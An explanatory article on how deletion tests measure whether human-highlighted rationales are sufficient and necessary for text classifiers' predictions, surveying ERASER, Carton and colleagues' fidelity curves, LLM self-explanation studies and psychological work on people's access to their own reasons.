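# Sufficiency and necessity of human-highlighted evidence for model predictions

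## What it means for a highlighted span to be sufficient or necessary

Text classification is the task of assigning one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, true or false for a factual claim, or abusive or harmless for a comment. Most classifiers learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled by hand. Since 2007, researchers have often asked annotators to also mark the words or sentences that justify each label. Researchers call the marked words a "human rationale"; a plainer name is "highlighted span".

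*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives the example of a film review, labeled negative, that calls its subject "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will waste no more words on it. An annotator who highlights "extraordinarily horrendous" has given a reason for the label that few readers would dispute. But the remark about wasting words also shows the reviewer's opinion, so readers would still recognize the review as negative if the highlighted words were blacked out. A model given only those two words might or might not predict the same label.

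Sufficiency and necessity measure these two possibilities. A span is sufficient for a model to the extent that the model's prediction holds when the span is the only input. It is necessary to the extent that deleting it from the text weakens the prediction. Most papers call necessity "comprehensiveness". A deletion test is any measurement that removes or masks part of a text and records the change in the prediction.

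### What people collect spans for

Highlighting began as a way to get more out of each labelled text. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) reasoned that a review's label doesn't show a learning algorithm which of the review's hundreds of words mattered. One of the three highlighted an average of 8.55 spans in each of 1,800 film reviews. They then made "contrast" copies of each review, each lacking one highlighted span, and trained a simple linear classifier with the added constraint that it classify the original more confidently than the copies by a set margin. With all the training reviews in use, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

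Zaidan and colleagues made the contrast copies by deleting spans, to teach a model that the spans matter. Later researchers used the same deletion as a necessity test, to find out whether the spans matter to a model. In the 2007 experiments, an ordinary classifier got worse, as one would expect, when Zaidan and colleagues cut the spans out of the training reviews, and worse still when they trained it on the spans alone. This gave some reason to doubt that the spans held everything a model needs, though the second result was also affected by the fact that the classifier had trained on fragments and then had to classify whole reviews.

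Training models is still one use of human highlights. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) applies this to chatbots. Annotators compare two answers to a query, highlight the passages they like or dislike, and tick a reason for each.

Researchers also use human spans as the correct answers for grading machine explanations, which usually list the words or passages on which a model supposedly relied. *Jevidence* (2026), for instance, scores explanation methods partly on whether at least one of their top-ranked passages overlaps with something a person marked. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) uses a dataset of contracts whose training portion has 7,191 labels and 559,215 yes-or-no decisions about whether a given passage is evidence. It uses those decisions only after training, to measure how well a model has recovered the evidence.

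The remaining use of a highlighted span is to let people check a label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, considered fields such as medicine, where a prediction may decide a patient's treatment and someone must be able to verify its basis. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, imagine a person who must classify a large collection of documents and make sure the classifications make sense. Reading one phrase is quicker than reading a page, but it only works as a check if the phrase is enough on its own to justify the label.

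Lei and colleagues built sufficiency into their model. One network, the generator, picks words from the text, and another, the encoder, makes its prediction from those words alone. Training penalises the pair for wrong predictions, for picking many words, and for picking scattered words instead of phrases. In a beer review that gives five stars for appearance, for example, the generator should pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They used human highlights only to evaluate the model, not to train it. About 96% of the words the generator picked for appearance were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance.

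A span can be sufficient without being a reason for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that infers the label itself, then picks the first word of the text whenever the label is 0 and the last word whenever it is 1. The encoder can then predict the label perfectly from the word's position, regardless of its meaning, a problem called label leakage. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues added the condition that the label must be more uncertain given only the unpicked words than given only the picked ones, by at least a fixed amount. The leaking generator fails this condition because it leaves nearly all the real evidence among the unpicked words.

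DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned sufficiency and necessity into standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets with human-highlighted spans, covering film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension and clinical trial reports, among other things. DeYoung and colleagues wrote that human spans should "by definition" be sufficient to make predictions but might not be comprehensive, and for three of the datasets they had people mark the evidence that earlier annotators had left unmarked. They applied the sufficiency and necessity scores to machine-chosen spans, however, and used the human spans as the reference for a separate score. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, were the first to run the deletion tests systematically on human spans, and they found that these spans often score poorly.

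### The formulas

Carton and colleagues start from the label that a model predicts on the full text, and follow the probability that the model gives to that label as the input changes. Four readings are enough: p(full) on the full text, p(span) on the span alone, p(rest) on what remains after deletion of the span, and p(empty) on an empty input. The basic scores are

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(span))

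necessity = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))

Both lie between 0 and 1, and for both a higher number speaks for the span.

DeYoung and colleagues report sufficiency with the opposite sign. Their score is the drop, p(full) − p(span), so zero is good and a large number is bad. Many later papers keep this convention, including *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which version each one uses. The direction of the necessity score is the same in both versions.

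The two versions also differ when the model gives the label a higher probability from the span alone than from the full text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) shows this with a film-review snippet, where the span "the greatest family-oriented" yields a higher probability of "positive" than the full snippet does. The ERASER score is then negative. In Carton and colleagues' version, the max(0, …) term sets the difference to zero, so the span gets a perfect 1. Kamp and colleagues think the negative values are informative because they show that the surrounding words lower the label's probability, and they prefer to read the whole score as a measure of the context's impact.

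Raw scores have a more serious defect: they depend on what the model predicts when it is given no text. Suppose a model has learned that most comments are harmless and predicts "harmless" even for a blank page. Every span in a harmless comment will then look sufficient, including an empty one. Carton and colleagues found this with a friendly Wikipedia comment in which the annotator had correctly highlighted no attack. The empty span scored 0.971 for sufficiency.

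Their remedy is to use the empty input as a baseline. The gap between the full text and the empty input, max(0, p(full) − p(empty)), is the "null difference", and it represents everything the text contributes to the prediction. The normalised scores are

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the span − sufficiency of the empty input) / (1 − sufficiency of the empty input)

normalised necessity = necessity of the span / necessity of the whole text

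with any result below 0 or above 1 set to the nearest limit. Both denominators equal the null difference, so the formulas come down to something simpler:

normalised sufficiency = (p(span) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

normalised necessity = (p(full) − p(rest)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

Normalised sufficiency is the share of the text's contribution that the span recovers by itself, and normalised necessity is the share that is lost when the span is removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, later used the same scores for machine-chosen spans.

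An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95 on a full review, 0.60 on the highlighted span alone, 0.90 on the review without the span, and 0.50 on an empty input.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1 − (0.95 − 0.60) | 0.65 |
| Sufficiency with ERASER's sign | 0.95 − 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Necessity | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |
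| Sufficiency of the empty input | 1 − (0.95 − 0.50) | 0.55 |
| Normalised sufficiency | (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) | 0.22 |
| Normalised necessity | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.11 |

The span alone has a sufficiency of 0.65, only 0.10 above the 0.55 that a blank page would score. The full review raises the probability by 0.45 over the blank page, and deleting the span from the review lowers it by only 0.05.

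Normalisation makes the scores unstable when the null difference is small. If the model had given "negative" a probability of 0.93 on the empty input, the null difference would be 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in either of the other probabilities would move a normalised score by 0.5. If the empty input gives the label at least as high a probability as the full text does, the denominator is zero and the scores are undefined.

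### Redundancy and dependence

A highlighted span can be a good reason for a label and still score badly on necessity if the evidence is redundant, meaning that several parts of the text each support the label and no single part is necessary. In the invented review "A wonderful story and a wonderful cast", an annotator has highlighted the first "wonderful". Deleting it barely changes the prediction, because the other "wonderful" supports the label just as well. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.90 on the span alone, 0.90 on the rest and 0.50 on an empty input, normalised sufficiency is 0.89 and normalised necessity is 0.11. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss a review that repeats the word "great" and hold that highlighting one occurrence is a valid justification, even though the model might rightly use another. In their view, a valid span must be sufficient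 but need not include all the evidence. They regard the requirement to include all of it as something researchers need to test explanations.

Suppose an annotator highlights "dull" in "Nobody could call this film dull", which is labelled positive. The word is relevant because the sentence is about dullness, but alone it suggests the opposite label. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full sentence, 0.05 on "dull", 0.45 on the sentence without "dull", and 0.50 on an empty input. Normalised sufficiency is then 0, its minimum, and normalised necessity is 1, its maximum. This pattern is called dependence. The words support the label only in combination, so one without the others is insufficient. Dependence can also occur between sentences. In "The bridge opened in 1932. It closed for repairs ten years later", the second sentence is the obvious one to highlight for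 the claim that the bridge closed in 1942, but it cannot establish the claim without the date in the first.

Real reviews often contain passages that readers can take as evidence for either label. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, one annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label. Another annotator, who had misjudged the same review as negative, highlighted part of that passage as a reason for the negative label.

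Deletion tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Redundancy and dependence both violate the independence assumption. If contributions added up, the gain from showing the span alone, p(span) − p(empty), would equal the loss from deleting it, p(full) − p(rest), and the two normalised scores would always agree. Redundancy makes the loss smaller than the gain, and dependence makes it larger. In the worked example, the gain is 0.10 and the loss is 0.05, which suggests redundancy. The comparison is only a rough guide because a probability cannot rise above 1, so two strong but unrelated clues will look redundant when either one alone brings the model close to certainty.

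Carton and colleagues devised a finer test of how the words within a span work together. They move a random fraction of the span's words back into the remainder, from none to all in steps of 5%, and recompute both normalised scores at each step. If the words duplicate one another, sufficiency declines slowly because the words left in the span still indicate the label, while necessity declines fast because returning a single word to the remainder is enough to restore the prediction. If the words depend on one another, sufficiency collapses early, while necessity stays high because a few returned words do little to restore the prediction. A slow decline in both suggests that the annotator marked many irrelevant words.

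### The model's own prediction and the correct label

The discussion so far concerns the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. The correct label is a separate target, though the two are easily confused. Span-only accuracy uses the correct label: it is the share of examples that a model labels correctly when it receives only the spans.

Sufficiency can be low even when accuracy rises or stays the same. Suppose a model misreads a sarcastic review and predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.80, although the correct label is "negative". Given only the highlighted span, it correctly predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.90. The probability of its original prediction has dropped from 0.80 to 0.10, so sufficiency is only 0.30. In the worked example, sufficiency was also well below 1, but accuracy would not have fallen, because "negative" was still the most likely label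 at 0.60.

The literature has blurred the distinction between the model's prediction and the correct label from the start. Lei and colleagues require that the picked words lead to "nearly the same prediction" as the full text, but in training they minimise the distance from the correct rating. Yu and colleagues define their conditions for the correct label, and Bastings and colleagues call a span sufficient if it allows a correct prediction. DeYoung and colleagues wrote ERASER's formula for the predicted class, but Kamp and colleagues use it with the correct label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) returns to the model's original prediction, and describes the two deletion tests as the common way to measure whether an explanation reflects the model.

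Whether to compare the model's span-only prediction with the correct label or with its original prediction depends on whether the annotator or the model is being evaluated. Annotators highlight words as reasons for a label they believe, or have been told, is correct, so span-only accuracy comes closer to testing their claim, provided the model is competent. Sufficiency measures how well the span alone reproduces a particular model's predictions, including its mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an evaluation of how well an explanation reflects the model should not use correct labels, because people need explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones.

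"Correct" is ambiguous when a model can use knowledge from outside the text. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial language models short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with a celebrity. Some texts contained nothing about the person's work, so the only valid answer to a question about occupation was "cannot determine". One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for invented names. Of the labels it supplied from memory, 98.6% were true of the celebrity. Nearly all of them would pass a check against outside facts, although no span in the text supports them.

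### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, or if it matches what they would have marked themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning the model never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst outcome.

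They also describe an imaginary system that displays random content words as its "explanation" when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation was false. An explanation's usefulness to people is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. Human approval is not evidence either, because a person who could tell by inspection how the model reached its answer would not need an explanation.

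Overlap with human spans measures plausibility, while the deletion tests are meant to measure faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues included both kinds of score in ERASER for this reason, and described how to measure faithfulness as an open problem. The two kinds of score do not reliably rise together. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite earlier work in which the two did not correlate, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a tension between them.

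A deletion test on a human-highlighted span uses the model's behavior to test evidence that a person chose. The annotator marked the span without any knowledge of the model, often years before it was built, so nothing in the procedure makes the span faithful to that model. A high score means that the person's stated reason and the model's actual grounds happen to coincide. A low score means either that they do not or that the test failed to detect that they do, and it does not show where the fault lies. A span can also be faithful or unfaithful to the annotator's own decision, but a test that only queries a model cannot settle that directly.

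### Four explanations of the mismatch

Annotators may misreport their reasons, marking words that sound like good reasons when something else in the text decided the label for them. Models may rely on different evidence than people do, including shortcuts, features that predict the label in a particular dataset without being a good reason for it. The annotation task may also differ from what the test measures. For example, annotators may mark enough text to convince a reader when the test requires everything that bears on the label. The deletion test itself may also be misleading, because a text with most of its words missing is out-of-distribution, or unlike the model's training data. The model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles the full text.

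## What the measurements found

Carton and colleagues tested human-highlighted spans on six datasets and four kinds of model. In three of the datasets, the model classifies a single text. In the other three, it classifies how a document relates to a claim, a question or a second sentence.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Mean text length (words) | Mean span length (words) | Share highlighted |
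|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | whether a Wikipedia comment contains a personal attack | 51.8 | 6.5 | 19.1% |
| SST | whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34.6% |
| Movie | whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 774.3 | 82.4 | 11.3% |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 321.7 | 69.8 | 22.9% |
| FEVER | whether a Wikipedia excerpt supports or refutes a claim | 320.7 | 53.6 | 24.0% |
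| E-SNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 21.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% |

The datasets' spans were produced in different ways. WikiAttack annotators had to mark every personal attack and E-SNLI annotators every relevant word, but Movie annotators were not told to find all the evidence. A MultiRC span is two to four sentences that a reader needs to answer the question. A FEVER span is one continuous passage plus the claim itself. Carton and colleagues generated the SST spans with a program, using annotators' sentiment ratings of every phrase in a snippet instead of highlighted reasons. The program kept a phrase if its rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it.

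They trained four classifiers on the full texts of each dataset. Logistic regression adds up learned weights for the features of a text, a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network that reads the words in order. The fourth, RoBERTa, is a language model with about 117 million parameters, pretrained on a large body of general text. For the deletion tests, they removed the unwanted words from the input without leaving placeholders.

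### Scores for whole spans

RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models on all six datasets, but on five of them the human-highlighted spans were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Mean sufficiency for RoBERTa was 0.77 on E-SNLI, 0.85 on MultiRC and about the same on SST. Necessity ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and was far lower for logistic regression and the random forest.

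Differences in confidence could produce both rankings even if all the models used the spans equally well. Carton and colleagues noticed that logistic regression often gave its predicted label on SST a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7. A classifier might give "negative" a probability of 0.60 on a full review and 0.50 on an empty input. An empty span would then score 0.90 for sufficiency, and deleting the entire review would lower the probability by only 0.10, so no span is likely to score much above 0.10 for necessity. If another classifier gave probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50, an empty span would score only 0.52 for sufficiency, and deleting the entire review would score 0.48 for necessity. Normalising the scores does remove the weaker models' general lead in sufficiency.

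RoBERTa's necessity scores are harder to dismiss as mere changes in confidence. A score of 0.4 means that deleting every highlighted word lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.4 on average. With only two labels, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would leave the prediction unchanged. The same average could also come from a mixture of texts where deletion changes almost nothing and texts where it reverses the prediction. The normalised scores of individual texts did vary widely on WikiAttack, Movie and MultiRC.

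Annotation instructions did not reliably predict how necessary the highlighted evidence was. Movie had the second-highest necessity score for RoBERTa, behind E-SNLI, although its annotators were free to leave evidence unmarked and highlighted only about a ninth of each review. WikiAttack and SST, whose highlighted spans should contain all the relevant evidence, scored lower.

The scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalised sufficiency and necessity kept fluctuating for several more passes, especially sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, necessity did not peak at the same point as accuracy. Carton and colleagues describe most of the fluctuation as mild, but large enough to determine which of two closely matched models scores higher.

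### Differences between labels

Annotators highlighted very different amounts of text for different labels. In WikiAttack they marked about 35% of the words in comments that contained a personal attack, and less than 5% in harmless ones. In E-SNLI they marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence implied the other, but 16% when the sentences neither implied nor contradicted each other. Both gaps arise because annotators cannot highlight something that is absent, such as an attack in a harmless comment.

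Sufficiency for RoBERTa was fairly similar across labels, except on E-SNLI. On WikiAttack, it was somewhat higher for harmless comments because their highlighted spans are mostly empty and the model predicts "harmless" when given empty input. Necessity was low for these comments because deleting an empty span leaves the text unchanged.

Span length cannot explain the large differences in necessity between labels on Movie, MultiRC and FEVER, where annotators highlighted similar amounts for both labels. On FEVER, deleting refuting evidence had a larger effect than deleting supporting evidence. Carton and colleagues considered whether refuting evidence may be rarer in a text, so that nothing else can replace it, or whether the model may predict "supports" by default, even without evidence. The gap closed after normalisation, which favours the second explanation.

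The gap remained on Movie, where spans were more necessary for negative reviews than for positive ones, and on MultiRC, where they were more necessary for false answers than for true ones. The reason is unclear, beyond the general suggestion that the meaning of the task interacts with what the model learns. A single necessity score for either dataset averages two quite different results.

### Fidelity curves

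Carton and colleagues also ran their finer test, which moves a growing random share of a span's words back into the rest of the text. Plotting the two normalised scores against that share gives two "fidelity curves". Each point averages several random draws. The curves start at the whole span's scores and end at zero, when the span is empty.

The two curves can bend in opposite directions, as a hypothetical span of four words shows. Suppose the rest of the text contains no evidence and one of the four words moves out of the span. If any one of the words is enough to establish the label, sufficiency stays at 1 because three remain in the span, but necessity drops to 0 because the word that moved restores the prediction by itself. If the label requires all four words, sufficiency drops to 0 because the three left in the span can't establish it, while necessity stays at 1 because the word that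 moved can't either.

| Sufficiency | Necessity | Reading | Datasets with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| drops slowly | drops fast | redundancy: the words duplicate one another | WikiAttack, SST, Movie |
| drops fast | drops slowly | dependence: the words work only in combination | E-SNLI, MultiRC |
| drops fast | drops fast | brevity: few words, each predictive by itself | FEVER |
| drops slowly | drops slowly | irrelevance: many of the words contribute nothing | none |

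All three single-text tasks showed redundancy, most clearly Movie, which makes sense because critics who dislike a film tend to say so repeatedly. E-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence, which also fits their design. Answering a MultiRC question requires combining several sentences, and an E-SNLI label depends on comparing words across two sentences.

The FEVER result is less clear. Carton and colleagues group FEVER with the other document-and-question tasks as relatively dependent, but its necessity fell fast, unlike that of the other two. They attribute the fast drop to irrelevant words, but according to their own key to the curves, it would be a sign of brevity. The FEVER span also includes the claim, so deleting the span removes the statement that the model is supposed to check, and some of the effect may come from the missing claim rather than the missing evidence.

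The distinction between brevity and irrelevance is generally unreliable. Suppose one word in a ten-word span provides all the evidence. When a random half of the span is moved out, that word stays behind in half of the draws, so average sufficiency and average necessity are both 0.5. Both are also 0.5 if each of the ten words provides a tenth of the evidence. The average curves are the same straight line in both cases, although nine of the ten words are useless in the first and none are in the second. Redundancy and dependence are safer to infer because they push the two curves to opposite sides of that line.

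Even a clear sign of redundancy concerns only the words inside the span. A necessity curve that starts low is evidence that the unmarked text also supports the label, which would make the whole span unnecessary. The curve generally started lower for the single-text tasks than for the document-and-question tasks. Together, the two findings suggest that reviews and comments repeat their evidence both within the spans and outside them. With only six datasets, Carton and colleagues could not separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions or the particular texts.

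### Spans alone on newer small models

Kamp and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test five years later with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They trained each model three times per task. Their data included SST, E-SNLI, collections of arguments and hateful posts, and two grammar and name-recognition datasets in which the span is the phrase or name the model has to detect.

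Sufficiency scores for the same spans varied by model. For BERT, the probability of the correct label was usually lower with the span alone than with the full text. For ModernBERT it was higher overall, so the surrounding words lowered it on balance. On E-SNLI, BERT's results differed greatly from those of the other three models. Kamp and colleagues suggest that missing connecting words may affect some models differently from others. A sufficiency score describes a set of spans used with a particular model, so researchers cannot apply it to another model, even one of about the same size.

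Several annotators marked each post in the collection of hateful posts, so generous spans, which contain every word that any annotator marked, could be compared with strict spans, which contain only the words that all of them marked. For all four models, the probability dropped less with the generous spans. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that disputed words carry useful information. The comparison does not establish that, because the generous spans are also longer, and showing a model more of a text usually brings its prediction closer to the one it makes on the whole text.

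They also found, to their surprise, that texts with a large drop tended to be ones the model had classified correctly. For BERT on one argument-detection task, predictions were right wherever the drop exceeded 0.50 and wrong wherever the probability rose by more than 0.50. Much of this follows from the formula, which here uses the probability of the correct label. With two labels, that probability can fall by more than 0.50 only if it was above 0.50 on the full text, so the prediction was correct. It can rise by more than 0.50 only if it started below 0.50, so the prediction was wrong. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the spans.

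### Instruction-following models

The models in these experiments learned each task from thousands of labelled examples. Current language models can do such tasks from a written instruction and can also list the words that supposedly decided their answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared those lists with the spans that people highlighted. The revised study covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

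For sentiment, Brandl and Eberle used short film-review sentences from SST, with spans that people had highlighted as reasons. One set had 263 English sentences with about eight annotators each, and a word counted as highlighted if roughly half of them had marked it. Another had 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian. The harder set had 989 news articles, averaging about 945 word-pieces, in which annotators had marked evidence for official warning signs of forced labour. Brandl and Eberle chose the four most common signs and asked the models about each one separately. They also had three people highlight evidence for and against 104 claims about climate change.

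Brandl and Eberle asked a model for the relevant words in the sentiment sentences and news articles only after it had answered correctly. For the climate claims, the model first picked out words for or against the claim in five statements from Wikipedia and then judged the claim. The researchers measured the overlap between the model's words and the human spans with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

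| Texts | Kappa, range across the four models |
|---|---|
| English film-review sentences | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was highest where a few obvious words are enough to identify the evidence. Evidence of overtime contains words like "hours", "days" and "12", while evidence that an employer abused someone's vulnerability can be almost any description of hardship. Low agreement with people does not always mean that a model chose badly. On the climate claims, the three annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another, so the best model's 0.24 was closer to the human level than it looks.

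Brandl and Eberle then ran a deletion test on the sentiment sentences and the forced-labour articles. They masked the words of a span step by step and tracked the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. If the gap falls quickly, the prediction depends on words in that span. They tested the human spans, the models' own lists, and words that two standard attribution methods had picked out by tracing the prediction back through the network.

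Masking human spans weakened the predictions, but masking the models' own lists was overall at least as effective, especially in the first 10% of masked text, and caused the steepest falls, within the first 5 to 10%. On the forced-labour articles, the gap between the two answers often shrank sharply and then widened again as masking continued, though less markedly for human spans. Brandl and Eberle suspect that the articles contain conflicting evidence, so that removing one influential phrase changes what another one means. If they are right, this is a case of dependence in long texts that a single score for the whole span would not have shown.

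The order of masking strongly affects these results. For the main comparison, Brandl and Eberle repeatedly searched each span for the word whose removal hurt the prediction most and masked it, taking three words at a time in the articles. When they masked the models' own words in random order, the pronounced early dip disappeared. The main curves therefore show how much masking the best-chosen words in a span can damage the prediction. This is a more favourable test than measuring the effect of the span as a whole, because a span with two decisive words and thirty that have no effect can do very well on it.

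The study also does not test sufficiency, because the models never see a span by itself. Since it covers only correct predictions, it cannot show how much the human evidence matters when a model is wrong. This limitation has little effect on the results for sentiment, where the models were right on nearly all of the English sentences, but it matters more for forced labour, where F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.25 to 0.79. The forced labour articles that the models classified correctly are probably those with the plainest evidence, so the human spans may look more effective than they would across the whole collection. The masking test excludes the climate claims because there was no clear way to apply the attribution methods to a set of separate statements.

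People and models also appeared to choose different kinds of words. Among the most influential words on the forced-labour articles, the human selections tended towards the stories of individuals ("victims", "poverty", "children", "She told me"), while the models' selections tended towards facts and procedures, such as "trafficking", "bail", "hundreds" and "Xinjiang". Brandl and Eberle first found this contrast by giving GPT-5 up to 50 word lists per group and asking it to summarise the differences, then checked it with word statistics.

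The statistics support it only modestly. Common function words such as "the" and "of" made up about 34 to 39% of the human selections and 35 to 38% of the models', and the variety of vocabulary was also similar. Names of organisations were more frequent in the models' selections in several comparisons, but by at most 0.7 percentage points. On the film reviews and the climate claims, the most frequent words did not differ meaningfully. The attribution methods differed most, often selecting web addresses, publishers' names and the hidden marker at the start of the model's input.

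### Larger models in 2026

No one appears to have published a deletion test of human-highlighted spans on larger or closed models in 2026, so we don't know how the strongest current models respond when given only the span or everything except it.

The closest work, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on the film reviews and E-SNLI. Each model classified a text, made the smallest edit that it predicted would change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. On film reviews, the edit changed the answer 4% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. For Qwen, the rate rose from 12% to 87%.

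Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of edits that fell inside human spans, which was 0.50 to 0.59 for the largest models and 0.26 to 0.34 for the smallest. The lowest share, 0.26, comes from E-SNLI, where highlighted words make up about a quarter of the text, so random edits would produce roughly the same result. The largest models exceed that rate, but close to half of their edits still fall outside the human spans.

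Greater overlap with human-highlighted spans did not always mean more influence on the model's answer. Telling a model to name the decisive words before editing them usually raised the overlap, but did not consistently make the edits better at changing the answer. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.60 while the edits' success rate fell from 94% to 83%. The instruction seems to have steered that model towards words that look like reasons to a person but have less influence on its answer.

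These results cannot replace a necessity score. Deleting "dull" only removes a reason for one label, while changing it to "engaging" also adds a reason for the other. In a review that criticises a film five times, replacing one criticism with strong praise might change the model's prediction even though deleting it would not.

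## The view that annotators misreport what decided the label

The most direct explanation for the low scores is that annotators highlighted the wrong words. If something else led an annotator to the label, a model given only the highlighted words lacks the real evidence, while a model given the rest of the text still has it. Annotators might not know their real reason, or they might know it but mark only the most striking words that support the label. They might also click through the task without much thought.

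### Not knowing the real reason

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgements, even seconds later. In one experiment, a deletion test with human readers, they gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full extract, while others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. Leaving out either description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib description said it had increased the impact.

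In another experiment, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgement by reporting what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they decided. If so, people who never made the judgement should give the same reasons as people who did. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to work as a crisis counsellor, then rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her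 interview. Participants then estimated how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file estimated how much such facts would affect their ratings.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
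| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants and observers agreed closely even where both were wrong. For highlighting, this means that agreement between annotators is poor evidence that their spans show what decided their labels. Several readers might label a review negative because of its overall sour tone, yet all highlight "horrendous" because they know it is the kind of word that makes a review negative.

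*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) draws on this research to question whether annotators can give valid reasons for their labels. Tan also cites admissions decisions, where people have used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

The same table also suggests a limit to the argument. People accurately reported what affected their ratings of intelligence because the facts that mattered were the ones people expect to matter. Judging whether a film review is negative seems closer to judging intelligence than to liking someone, since words of criticism are a plausible cause of the judgment and usually the actual cause. Nisbett and Wilson's theory therefore predicts fairly accurate highlighting for ordinary sentiment and worse highlighting where something unexpected influences the label.

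Their evidence has other weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Each correlation in the table covers only five facts, and critics who reanalysed that experiment concluded that participants did have some access to their own reasons. The *Rabbit, Run* result also faces the same objection as deletion tests on models. A story about a drowned baby contains plenty of other upsetting material, so the crib description could have contributed to the impact without being necessary for it.

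Tan's second argument is that people can label a text correctly without being able to explain the label. It comes from Wilson and Keil (1998), who observe in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* that most drivers can predict that turning the ignition switch will start the car, but few can explain in any detail why. Someone who can explain it can also predict what will happen if a part of the engine is damaged or missing. Being able to explain something therefore implies being able to predict it, but not the reverse.

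However, highlighting demands less than this kind of explanation, because annotators only have to point to the evidence. Tan acknowledges that highlighted evidence contains no information about how it leads to the label. Wilson and Keil also note that explaining something afterwards can be easier than predicting it, as when a person's behaviour makes sense only in hindsight. Annotators who know the correct label before they start highlighting have this advantage, which helps them find good reasons but also lets them find reasons that played no part in anyone's decision.

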